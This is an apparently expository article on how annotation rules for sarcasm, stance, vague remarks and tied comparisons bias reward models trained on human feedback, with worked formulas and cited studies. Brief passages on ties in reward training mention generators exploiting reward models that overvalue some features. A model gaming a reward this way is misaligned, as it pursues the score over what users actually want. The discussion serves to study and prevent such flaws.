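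In two rounds of collection, 188 people wrote the replies in the corpus. Each writer replied to all the situations before learning that the study was about sarcasm, and then rated their own replies on a six-point scale. Six other people rated each writer's replies on the same scale in the first round, and four did in the second. Writers counted 31% of the replies as sarcastic and readers counted 34%. Writers and readers can disagree about many individual texts even when their totals are similar, as the *iSarcasm* figures show.

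The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on each kind of label, after balancing the classes, and tested each model on held-out labels of the same kind. These are the F-scores:

| Model | Author labels | Reader labels | Author labels, with situation | Reader labels, with situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

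Reader labels were easier to predict every time, by 3 to 5 points. Showing the model the situation as well as the reply improved results by 1 to 3 points, a small gain for a dataset built around situations. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that the models behave like passive observers, who must infer an author's motives from outside.

A high score shows that a model agrees with the labels it was tested on, not that those labels capture what the developer wants, so it does not show that reader labels are better. Readers and models work from the same text, so a model can learn to react to the cues that readers react to. An author also knows things that are not in the text, such as what happened at the book signing. A rule that labels every remark containing "great" as positive would be perfectly predictable, but it would still put Y ahead of X. Two smaller differences also favour the reader labels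 here. Several people rated each reply, which should cancel some chance variation, and the training set with reader labels was about 8% larger.

The same caution applies to comparisons between datasets. Classifiers with F-scores of up to 0.874 on older sarcasm datasets reached at most 0.364 on *iSarcasm*, where human readers reached 0.616. Calling every tweet in the table above sarcastic would give 0.32, so the models had learned very little about the authors' intent. Sarcasm is also rarer in *iSarcasm* than in most of the older datasets, which alone lowers F-scores.

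Testing models on other researchers' datasets might show which labels help a model generalize. Jang and Frassinelli tested theirs on scenes from television series, posts from debate forums, and tweets from a successor to *iSarcasm* that also has author labels. The models scored 0.39 to 0.59, where random guessing gives about 0.5 on balanced data. Models trained on the debate posts did no better on other datasets. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on their own test sets but 0.37 to 0.54 on the others, plausibly because they had learned to associate sarcasm with the anger and swearing common in online arguments.

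On the tweets with author labels, models trained on reader labels averaged 0.51 and those trained on author labels averaged 0.48. If author labels taught models to recognise intent in general, one would expect the models trained on them to score higher. But both scores are close to guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence. Jang and Frassinelli did not report the most useful test, which would be to train a model on the reader labels in their own corpus and score it against the author labels in that corpus.

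### Whose impression the label records

When a project labels irony by readers' impressions, it matters who the readers are, and *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* gives reasons why. Many ironic remarks depend on shared knowledge. For example, a joke about food being 80% halal makes sense only to someone who knows that food either is halal or isn't. The review also cites research in which older people had more trouble than younger people recognising intended sarcasm.

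Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *EPIC*, built a corpus to measure such differences. It contains 3,000 post-and-reply pairs from Twitter and Reddit, in the English of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. The researchers recruited annotators from the same five countries, recorded their age, gender and ethnicity, and kept every individual label. The 74 annotators gave each reply an average of 4.7 labels. On two thirds of the replies, at least one annotator disagreed with the others.

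The majority label represented some groups of annotators better than others. Annotators who identified as white agreed with it at an average kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for those who identified as Asian. Some difference is unsurprising, since 47 of the 74 annotators were white and contributed most of the votes. Annotators from Ireland averaged 0.50 and those from India 0.41, but that difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

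Frenda and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model on each group's majority labels and compared the models' predictions on the same replies. The models for men and women agreed on 85% of the replies. The lowest agreement between age-group models was 71%, for baby boomers and people aged roughly 26 to 41. The study had only three baby boomers, so that figure may reflect those individuals more than their generation.

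The country models have a similar weakness. Each country had about 15 annotators, who each labelled 200 replies, so a reply had about one label from each country, and its "British" label was usually one British person's opinion. Nine of the eleven group models scored lower on their own group's labels than on the whole pool's labels. The researchers interpret the differences between the models as differences in how groups perceive irony. Some surely are, but noise from so few labels would also make the models' predictions differ.

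The successor to this corpus, *MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024), allows a better check. It contains 18,778 conversations in nine languages, with 94,342 labels from 506 people. Its instructions define irony as something a speaker does intentionally, then tell annotators to mark it "as you perceive it". Each label therefore records a reader's impression of the speaker's intention, so even an unusual label is hard to call wrong.

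To find out which traits divide readers, they used a polarisation index. For one text and $k$ groups of annotators it is

$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k} a(G_w)\,\bigl(1-a(G)\bigr)$$

Here $a(G_w)$ is the agreement within group $w$ and $a(G)$ is the agreement among all annotators. The index is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if, for example, both men call a reply ironic and both women call it sincere. With five labels per text, such splits also arise by chance, so the researchers recalculated the index for random groups of the same sizes.

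Real groups were more polarised than random ones for nearly every trait and language, most consistently for age and student status, but the difference was small. In English, the polarisation index for age was 0.25 with real groups and 0.21 with random ones, and for gender it was 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the apparent division between groups would therefore also appear if the same annotators were divided at random. Age and background affect who sees irony, but knowing them would help little in predicting how an annotator will label a given reply.

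Casola and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-3.5, label the conversations, and correlated its answers with the average labels of annotators under 42 and of those aged 42 or over. In seven of eight languages the correlation was higher for the younger group (0.27 against 0.22 in English). They take this as a sign that the model shares young people's perspective. But there were more than 400 younger annotators and only about 80 older ones, and an average over more people contains less noise, which raises the correlation even if the model matches neither group better. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. The concern that a model reflects one group's perspective still applies when developers use a newer model to classify their users' remarks, because the labels then depend on that model's interpretation alone.

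The example of X and Y shows how much this could matter for a reward. If annotators recognise 80% of the ironic praise and make no other errors, they record 45% positive remarks for X and 34% for Y. If they recognise only 40%, they record 46% and 42%. X leads in both cases, but changing only the annotators cuts its lead from 11 points to 4. A shared task on learning from such disagreements later used both this corpus and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus.

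### The case for labelling by the words

The literal rule has practical advantages. Mohammad notes that a questionnaire about language is cheap to run and needs no special education, and that detailed instructions can backfire when annotators don't understand the subtleties or can't be bothered with them. The words are also the same for everyone, so a reader who has never heard of Steve's habits, or doesn't know what halal means, can still see that a remark contains praise. Annotators of different ages and countries should agree more often, and a developer can add new annotators later without changing what the label means.

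The evidence for that consistency is weaker than the argument for it. Mohammad gives no agreement figures for either questionnaire. The low kappas for sarcasm come from people who were guessing at intent, and there is no comparable figure for the same texts labelled by their words. Annotators who label the literal words may also disagree about remarks that mix praise and complaint, such as "Great, another answer that ignores my question".

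The formula provides a stronger defence of the literal rule, because it shows that the rule can raise a response's share of positive labels by no more than its share of ironic praise. If no response draws more than 3% ironic praise, the rule can change the order only of responses whose sincere praise differs by less than 3 percentage points. For many products that error would be smaller than the other errors in the data. A developer could check this by having annotators carefully read a few hundred remarks about each kind of response, with the conversation in view, and comparing the rates of ironic praise.

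Mohammad's separate answer for sarcasm is a compromise that adds fairly little work. Annotators label the words and flag what looks like mockery, and the developer decides afterwards how to use the flags. Counting every flagged remark as negative would also turn some sincere praise into complaints, because annotators will sometimes mistake it for mockery. If they made that mistake equally often for all responses, every response's share of sincere praise would shrink by the same factor, and ranking the responses by that share would give the same order.

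### The missing experiment with reward models

No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on literal labels and another on intended-meaning labels for the same remarks. The claim that the literal rule would lead a reward model to prefer Y is therefore derived from the arithmetic above and the earlier result that training pushes predictions towards the label frequencies.

Some related work connects irony or literal meaning to rewards without comparing labelling rules. *A Neural Approach to Irony Generation* (2019) describes a system that learns to rewrite plain sentences as ironic ones. Part of its reward is the increase in the probability of irony that a fixed classifier assigns, from the original sentence to the new one:

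$$R = p(\text{ironic}\mid\text{output}) - p(\text{ironic}\mid\text{input})$$

The system is rewarded for whatever was labelled ironic in the classifier's training data, whether the labels were based on hashtags, authors' intentions or readers' impressions. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) compares "literal" and "pragmatic" learners, but those words describe how the learner interprets feedback, not how annotators label it.

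The closest experiment concerns politeness, where words can be as misleading as they are in irony. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small language model attempt simulated shopping tasks every day and fine-tuned it every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. Simulated users sometimes gave up politely after a failure, and an early version of the judge classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with confidence above 0.9.

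The second version of the judge still counted polite surrenders as successes, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night of training. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs whose judge had access to the true outcomes, but they got worse later. Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, the share of accepted attempts that were failures had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the model's final performance.

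Misread praise can ruin a model that learns from it, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a labelling rule, because the versions of the judge differed in several ways. Kongsilp also trained directly on the accepted attempts, without a reward model, so a few bad labels may have done more harm than they would among the thousands that a reward model averages over.

In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures for which the customers had thanked the assistant. Those thanks were sincere, so a label based on the author's intent would also have recorded them as praise.

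## Marking vague text as unknown, neutral or tied

Kongsilp's judge did better once it began by checking whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. A check like that needs a label for users who haven't, and many annotation projects provide one, called "unknown", "none", "neutral" or "tie". This unknown rule spares annotators a guess, but its one label often covers four different states:

| State | What it describes | Example |
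|---|---|---|
| The author is neutral | A person's attitude | "It was all right, nothing special" |
| The text gives no clue | A text | "And what's the capital of Peru?" |
| The annotator cannot decide | A reader | "Hm, okay" |
| Two responses are equally good | A pair of responses | Two correct answers to the same sum |

Developers can train on an author's neutral opinion as they would on any other. A text that gives no clue to its author's opinion is more like a missing answer, since the author may be delighted or furious. An undecided annotator might decide after reading the rest of the conversation, and another might decide without it. Training should push the rewards of two responses together only when the responses are equally good.

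*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a scheme that separates some of these states. Annotators comparing two answers could choose A, B, "Tie" for equally good answers, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option still groups pairs of answers that an annotator may be sure are both wrong with items that nobody could judge reliably.

### Neutral authors and texts without a clue

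The stance data for SemEval-2016, a language processing competition, came from a questionnaire that distinguished neutral tweeters from tweets that didn't reveal a stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) asked at least eight crowdworkers about each tweet. The published dataset has over 4,000 tweets on five targets, including atheism and Hillary Clinton. Annotators could answer that the tweeter supports the target, is against it, is neutral towards it, or has left no clue. In a note under "neutral", the researchers told annotators not to choose it just because the tweet was neither for nor against the target. The tweet had to contain some evidence of neutrality, as in "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses."

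Annotators marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so the researchers merged that answer with "no clue" into a single class, "neither". In *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, slides on the same data, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence for either side does not imply a neutral stance. Merging the two answers loses little information here, because almost every "neither" means "no clue". It could lose more in chat data, where a user who types "fine" may really think the answer was middling. A developer who received only the merged label could not count these users.

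The questionnaire also required annotators to assign a stance to some tweets that gave no clue to the tweeter's own. If such a tweet echoed somebody else's stance, for instance in a quotation or retweet, they were to count the echoed stance.

The researchers gave a tweet a single label only if at least 60% of its annotators agreed, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, and set aside the 28% of tweets that fell short. On average, 73.1% of a tweet's annotators chose its most common label in the full data, compared with 81.85% in the tweets that remained. These figures imply an average of about 51% for the tweets set aside.

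Removing the tweets people disagree about raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the remaining labels became more accurate. Mohammad and colleagues mention both vague or ungrammatical tweets and poor work by annotators as causes. The competition's test data went through the same filter, so the winning system's F-score of 67.8 measures its performance on tweets whose stance people mostly agreed about.

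### Where annotators draw the line

Annotators who disagree about a text's stance often disagree about whether it has one. In *Mawqif-XT*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 996 Arabic tweets for its stance on women driving, electric cars or a three-term school year. The label "none" covered both tweets with no evidence of a stance and irrelevant tweets. All three annotators agreed on 63% of the tweets. Of the disagreements, 66.12% were between "none" and a label for or against the topic. Similarly, 67.76% of disagreements about the same tweets' sentiment involved "neutral".

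For stance, that comes to about 244 tweets, but only about 126 tweets in the whole dataset have "none" as their final label. So for at least 118 tweets, or 12% of the data, at least one annotator saw no stance but the final label gives one. A fourth annotator settled the disagreements by applying the guidelines, so that person's idea of sufficient evidence affected a sizeable part of the dataset.

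*Guidelines for Annotating Irony in Social Media Text* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2016) lets annotators mark an evaluation's polarity as "unknown" if it is ambiguous or lacks context, but asks them to choose positive or negative "as much as possible". One of its examples of unknown polarity is a tweet, tagged #sarcasm, whose author is surprised that somebody hasn't been recruited by an undercover agency.

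The same guidelines have a different rule for missing context when the question is whether a tweet is ironic. If annotators have too little context to understand the irony, they label the tweet "not ironic", which puts obscure tweets in the same class as sincere ones. However, they also record low, medium or high confidence in their answer, which keeps their doubt separate from the label with little extra work.

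A careful "none" label has little effect if systems aren't scored on it. In *StanceEval 2026*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on the *Mawqif-XT* tweets and ranked systems by their average F-score on the two sides, leaving out "none". They report that systems tuned to this measure often assigned a side to news headlines and neutral posts, though they base this on looking through outputs, not on a systematic error study.

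On the tweets about women driving, the winner's F-score averaged 0.90 over the two sides and 0.66 over all three classes, which implies a score of about 0.20 on "none". Only 34 of the 352 tweets had that label, so this estimate is uncertain. Still, a system can evidently win while doing badly on texts without a stance. A reward-model benchmark that contains only pairs with a clear winner has the same weakness, because it can't detect a model that wrongly favors one of two equally good responses.

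### How an unknown label changes the reward

Once annotators have marked a remark as unknown, a developer can drop it, count it as half a positive and half a negative, or treat it as an outcome of its own. Suppose a kind of response has drawn 100 remarks, of which 40 are clear praise, 10 are clear complaint and 50 are vague. Suppose also that 15 of the people who wrote vaguely were on the whole satisfied and 35 were not. These invented numbers give the following results:

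| Treatment of the 50 vague remarks | Share positive | Reward (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Count each by its author's real leaning | 55% | 0.20 |
| Count each as half a positive | 65% | 0.62 |
| Drop them | 80% | 1.39 |

Dropping vague remarks produces the largest error, even though every remaining label is correct. The error is a selection bias. Dissatisfied users were more likely to be vague, perhaps out of politeness, so most of the users removed were dissatisfied.

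Let $p$ be the true share of satisfied users. Let $u_+$ be the share of satisfied users whose remarks annotators mark as unknown, and $u_-$ the same share among dissatisfied users. After dropping, the log-odds of a positive label are

$$\log\frac{p\,(1-u_+)}{(1-p)\,(1-u_-)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{1-u_+}{1-u_-}$$

Dropping vague remarks does not change the reward if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave them ($u_+=u_-$). In the example, $u_+$ is 27% (15 of 55) and $u_-$ is 78% (35 of 45), so dropping them adds 1.19 to the reward. If a developer only needs the ranking, it is enough for the added term to be the same for every response.

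That condition can easily fail. Suppose a second response draws 70 clearly positive remarks and 30 clear complaints, for a reward of 0.85. More users liked it than liked the first response (70% against 55%), but when vague remarks are dropped, the first response has the higher reward, 1.39 to 0.85. Counting each vague remark as half praise and half complaint gives the right order here.

Halving is not always more accurate than dropping, though. Halving gives the true share when vague remarks split evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied users, and dropping gives it when they split in the same proportion as the clear ones. If 35 of the 50 vague remarks had come from satisfied users instead of 15, the true share would be 75%, and dropping (80%) would come closer than halving (65%).

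The bias can also go the other way. In the first sample from Peng and colleagues, most messages were neutral, but clear complaints far outnumbered clear praise. Many of the neutral users had presumably got what they wanted and moved on. If so, dropping their messages would make the responses look much worse than they were.

Even if "unknown" is treated as its own outcome, the developer still has to decide how much a vague remark is worth, because a reward is a single number. A model with three classes would learn to predict 40% praise, 10% complaint and 50% vague, which is accurate. Giving vague remarks a value of 0.5 would reproduce halving, while 0.3 would give the correct 55%. The developer can't get the 0.3 from the labels, but one way to estimate it is to ask some of the users who left vague remarks what they thought. With honest answers from a random 100 of them, the estimate of the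 overall share would usually be within about 5 percentage points of the truth.

### Two formulas for ties

For comparisons between responses, statisticians worked out how to give ties a probability of their own more than fifty years ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, is

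$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A})}$$

Davidson's, from 1970, is

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\mu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\mu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\mu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

The parameters $\nu$ and $\mu$ control how common ties are, and the two formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry when $\nu=1$ and $\mu=0$, respectively. Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who perceives the difference between two items with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, $\log\nu$. Davidson instead required that ties leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Some distributional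 reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response, also use tie thresholds, as Rao and Kupper's model does.

Chen and colleagues set $\nu=3$ and $\mu=1$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With those values and a true reward difference of 1.8, the formulas give:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Difference learned if ties are dropped | Difference learned if ties count half |
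|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 67% | 28% | 5% | 2.55 | 1.44 |
| Davidson | 51% | 41% | 8% | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The earlier condition for dropping ties harmlessly explains why the rows differ. Without a tie option, A would win 86% of the time and B 14%. Under Davidson's formula, 41% of each side's wins become ties, so dropping ties doesn't change the ratio of A's wins to B's. Under Rao and Kupper's, 22% of A's wins and 63% of B's become ties, because a judge who leans towards the worse response usually does so only slightly. Dropping ties then exaggerates A's advantage. A developer who wants to drop ties should first check which formula fits the annotators' answers better.

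Halving shrinks the difference under both formulas, but it is common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes its use in the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Halving doesn't affect the ranking if every item is compared with every other equally often. In that case, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Davidson's formula ranks items exactly as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. Preference data for reward models are seldom that balanced, since many responses appear in only one comparison.

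Neither formula gives the correct reward for the 100 remarks, which was 0.20. If we treat each remark as a comparison with an imaginary opponent whose reward is zero, Davidson's formula gives 1.39, the same as dropping the vague remarks, and Rao and Kupper's gives 0.90. Both formulas treat the two sides symmetrically, so they cannot represent users who hide complaints more often than praise.

### What forced guesses do

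A project can avoid these choices by removing the unknown option and making annotators guess, much as people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. The harm depends on how they guess. If annotators toss a coin for each of the 50 vague remarks, they record 65% positive on average, the same figure that halving gives. If they guess each user's leaning correctly 70% of the time, they record 61%, closer to the true 55%. But if they take every polite remark for praise, they record 90%, and the reward rises to 2.20, a larger error than dropping the remarks would cause.

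*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyses comparisons in which picking a winner amounts to tossing a coin. Its examples come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which every pair has a winner. In one, a user wants help with a running routine. The "chosen" response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the "rejected" one asks what kind of programme the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two responses almost the same score on average.

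If people's real judgements follow Rao and Kupper's formula and annotators guess at random on ties, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the results learns the difference

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)\,e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu\,e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the true one. With $\nu=3$, small differences shrink by about a quarter and large ones by at most 0.51. As with random labelling mistakes, the preferred response stays the same.

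This result depends heavily on the assumption that forced choices are random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie has still perceived a small difference in one direction. If judges reported that direction when forced to choose, their answers would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learned difference would be the correct 1.8. Real annotators probably do something between this and tossing a coin, unless they follow a habit such as choosing the longer response.

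*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) gives some indication of how good such guesses are. It compares people's votes between chatbot answers with two automatic methods. One was GPT-4.1, a language model that called only 4.25% of cases ties, and the other scored answers by the key facts they contained. Where people had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times. The fact-based method agreed 1,862 times and disagreed 817 times.

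The paper attributes GPT-4.1's larger number of reversals to its tendency to avoid ties. But GPT-4.1 also agreed with people more often overall. When both it and the voters chose a winner, it disagreed with them 32% of the time, compared with 30% for the fact-based method. About 60% of its extra verdicts matched the human vote (436 of a net 721). These extra verdicts contain some information, but they are wrong often enough to need less weight than a confident verdict.

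Chen and colleagues compared three ways of handling ties in one experiment: dropping them, forcing a preference, and modelling them as ties. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and derives an implicit reward from changes in the model's probabilities. A language model wrote 32 translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

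When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and named the slightly higher-scoring translation the winner, translation quality fell. When they used either tie formula instead, quality stayed about as high as with clear pairs alone, and the model drifted less from its starting point. They then tested how well each version distinguished new ties from clear pairs. The percentages below come from the runs with a weak drift penalty and use Rao and Kupper's formula for classification:

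| Treatment of tied pairs in training | Ties recognised | Clear pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 33% | 87% |
| Given a forced winner | 62% | 72% |
| Modelled with Rao-Kupper | 72% | 75% |

The model trained without ties usually strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, with an implied probability close to 0 or 1. This did not hurt its own translations, but it would be a serious fault in a reward model that another system is learning to exploit. The experiment defined ties by differences in a metric's score, so the results may not carry over to pairs that people find hard to judge. Liu and colleagues also found an advantage in modelling ties, but they too used artificial labels, generated by language models, because human preference data with ties were scarce.

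### What a tie or an even vote means

The tie formulas treat a tie as evidence that two rewards are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this assumption on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, 30–40% of which were draws. Rating systems normally move two chatbots' ratings closer after a draw. When the researchers skipped those updates, predictions of later votes, including draws, improved by 0.5–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

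Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two chatbots' ratings, which made almost no difference. Two chatbots with very different ratings can both answer an easy factual question correctly. Draws were 1.37 times as likely when a language model had rated the question as very easy, and 1.35 times as likely when the model had rated it as highly objective.

This is a reason to be careful with draws when ranking chatbots, but not necessarily when training a reward model. A reward model scores individual responses, and two correct answers to an easy question deserve equal scores. However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena are concentrated among pairs of chatbots with nearly even win rates against each other. Lee measured closeness by the votes between the two chatbots, while Tang and colleagues used their overall ratings,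 which may explain the different findings.

A near-even vote is ambiguous for another reason. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, one of two fluent answers may contain a subtle error that most annotators miss. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

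$$\ell = \eta+\beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a person would find after full consideration, $\beta$ is how much of it annotators' attention lets through, and $\eta$ is any default preference, such as for the answer shown first. With no default, a difference of 0.2 and full attention ($\beta=1$) gives 55% of votes to the better response. A difference of 2 with $\beta=0.1$ gives the same 55%. Collecting more votes measures the 55% more precisely, but doesn't reveal which case it is.

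Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B in 60% of votes and beats C in 60%, while B beats C in 88% because that difference is easy to see. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

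To look for such effects, Xing analysed Chatbot Arena votes after dropping ties, which made up 31% of them. The win rates contained more circular patterns than chance would produce (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores could fully explain them. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The misfit was small, and combining votes from different people and prompts could also have caused it. But the comparison suggests that a routine decision about ties can affect whether preferences look consistent with a single reward.

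Xing recommends recording how long annotators take. In an experiment where 25 people compared the angles of two bars, average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for equal pairs to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A single response time revealed a little about the size of the difference, more than the choice itself, which revealed almost nothing. Response times could therefore help to identify close pairs, but they may work less well for the hidden differences that concern Xing most. The differences between the bars were all in plain view, whereas an annotator who overlooks an error in a response might quickly call a tie.

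### Using ties on purpose

If two responses really are equal, a tie is useful training data. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, argues that training only on pairs with a winner encourages a model to exaggerate the differences between scores. A video generator can then exploit features that score higher than they should. The paper's remedy includes penalizing score differences between tied videos of good quality. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, turns each suitable tie into two training examples with opposite winners, because each image may be better in a different respect. For a model with a single overall score, this is equivalent to counting a tie as half a win for each image.

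Keeping ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) compares dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 when training models that predict what will happen in simple simulated puzzles, and the differences were small and inconsistent. A program identified the ties by comparing each prediction with the true outcome, so they were exact, and dropping them could not discard a slight preference.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use ties to stop models from rewarding irrelevant features such as length. They take a preferred response, change only features that should not matter, and train on both versions, with each labeled the winner equally often. The size of the correction is proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$, where $m$ is the difference between the rewards the model currently assigns to the two versions. If the model scores both versions the same, the tie has no effect. At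 a difference of 0.5 the correction is about a quarter of its maximum, and at 4 it is 96%.

Moya and colleagues therefore look for the ties on which the model has the strongest preference. Choosing ties this way reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. Choosing them by estimating each tie's effect did the same but took more computation.

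This works because they construct the ties themselves and have good reason to think the two versions are equally good. There is less reason to think so about pairs that annotators marked "cannot decide". If the model scores one text in such a pair much higher, it might have detected a real difference that people missed, and training on the pair as a tie would teach the model to ignore that difference.

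## Learning rewards from what users write

Annotators who mark a pair as tied or a tweet as "none" choose from a given list, but users of a chat assistant write whatever they like. Some researchers train models directly on those remarks. They build the annotation convention into software, as a formula for interpreting sentences or a prompt for a language model, and the software settles most hard cases without human review.

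### Literal and pragmatic listeners

A literal listener goes only by the conventional meaning of a speaker's words. A pragmatic listener also asks why the speaker chose those words and not others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, define both with the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical model of conversation from cognitive science. For a remark $u$ and a possible state of the world $w$, the literal listener $L_0$, the speaker $S_1$ and the pragmatic listener $L_1$ are

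$$L_0(w\mid u)\propto T(u,w),\qquad S_1(u\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,U(u,w)},\qquad L_1(w\mid u)\propto P(w)\,S_1(u\mid w)$$

Here $T(u,w)$ is 1 if the remark is true in that state and 0 if false, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the state before the remark. $U$ is the remark's usefulness, normally the logarithm of the probability a literal listener gives the true state, and $\beta$ is how reliably speakers pick the most useful remark.

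Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or middling. A user can write "great", which is true only of good answers, or "fine", which is true of both. A literal listener who reads "fine" still considers both equally likely. With $\beta=1$, a user with a good answer writes "great" two times in three, while a user with a middling answer always writes "fine". A pragmatic listener who reads "fine" therefore puts the chance of a middling answer at 75%.

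This helps with lukewarm remarks but not with sarcasm, because speakers in this basic version never write anything false. Both listeners therefore treat "great" as proof of a good answer. Sumers and colleagues cite extensions to metaphor and to non-literal uses of numbers, but the reward-learning systems described below don't use them.

### What pragmatic reading adds

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* tested both kinds of listener in a game. A robot had a few seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. A human teacher, who could see the values, then sent it chat messages. The literal model scored the sentiment of each message with a word-based tool and worked out what the message was about. "Good job" is about the shapes the robot has just collected, "Top left would have been better" is about the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" is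 about a colour. The model then assumed

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2)$$

where $\zeta$ is the sentiment, $\mathbf{f}$ lists the features the message is about and $w$ holds their unknown values. Praise therefore raises the estimated value of whatever the teacher seems to be praising.

The pragmatic model added two rules. It gave messages with a neutral tone a sentiment of +15 on a scale from −30 to 30, because teachers often wrote just "pink circles" when they meant pink circles were good. After each message, it lowered its estimates for every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned.

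The first rule is an annotation convention for vague text, and how well it works depends heavily on the game. Someone who names a shape to a robot that is looking for shapes is usually recommending it. In a chat log, the same rule would label "Hm, okay" as moderate praise.

With live teachers, the pragmatic model earned an average of 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for the literal model. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they could see their running score and the models could not. The experiment didn't test the two rules separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 8-point gain.

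With the paper's settings (a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5), the first message about a single feature moves its estimated value 98% of the way to the message's sentiment score, so a sarcastic "Good job" would badly distort that estimate. An assistant that learns a single person's preferences might be just as easy to mislead.

In the 2022 experiment, 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value depended on its colour and pattern. For each tourist, the guide chose from menus either an instruction, such as taking the spotted green mushroom, or a description, such as "spotted is +1". The researchers then compared how well different listeners would choose in later mushroom patches. Compared with literal reading, pragmatic reading raised the average reward by 0.423 for instructions and lowered it by 0.067 for descriptions. The best possible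 average reward was 1.75.

The pragmatic listener improved so much on instructions partly because the literal listener could infer so little from them. If the mushroom named in the instruction wasn't in the next patch, the literal listener chose at random, whereas the pragmatic listener could infer which features the guide must value. The pragmatic listener did worse on descriptions because it was built on the wrong assumption that guides would exaggerate if that would steer tourists better. Guides almost always chose true descriptions, but when one wrote that spots were worth +1, the model treated +2 as quite plausible.

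Chat users also write both instructions and descriptions. One dissatisfied ChatGPT user wrote "SHORTER", an instruction that doesn't evaluate the last answer, so a listener has to infer that the answer was too long. "That was too long" is a description, and a model that looks for another meaning in it will do worse if the user meant it literally.

The wording of a request is also evidence of what a user prefers. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more than the price, but a system that considered only the choice might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. In their game, one player received made-up preferences about features such as price and airline, and told another player in free text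 which of three flights to book.

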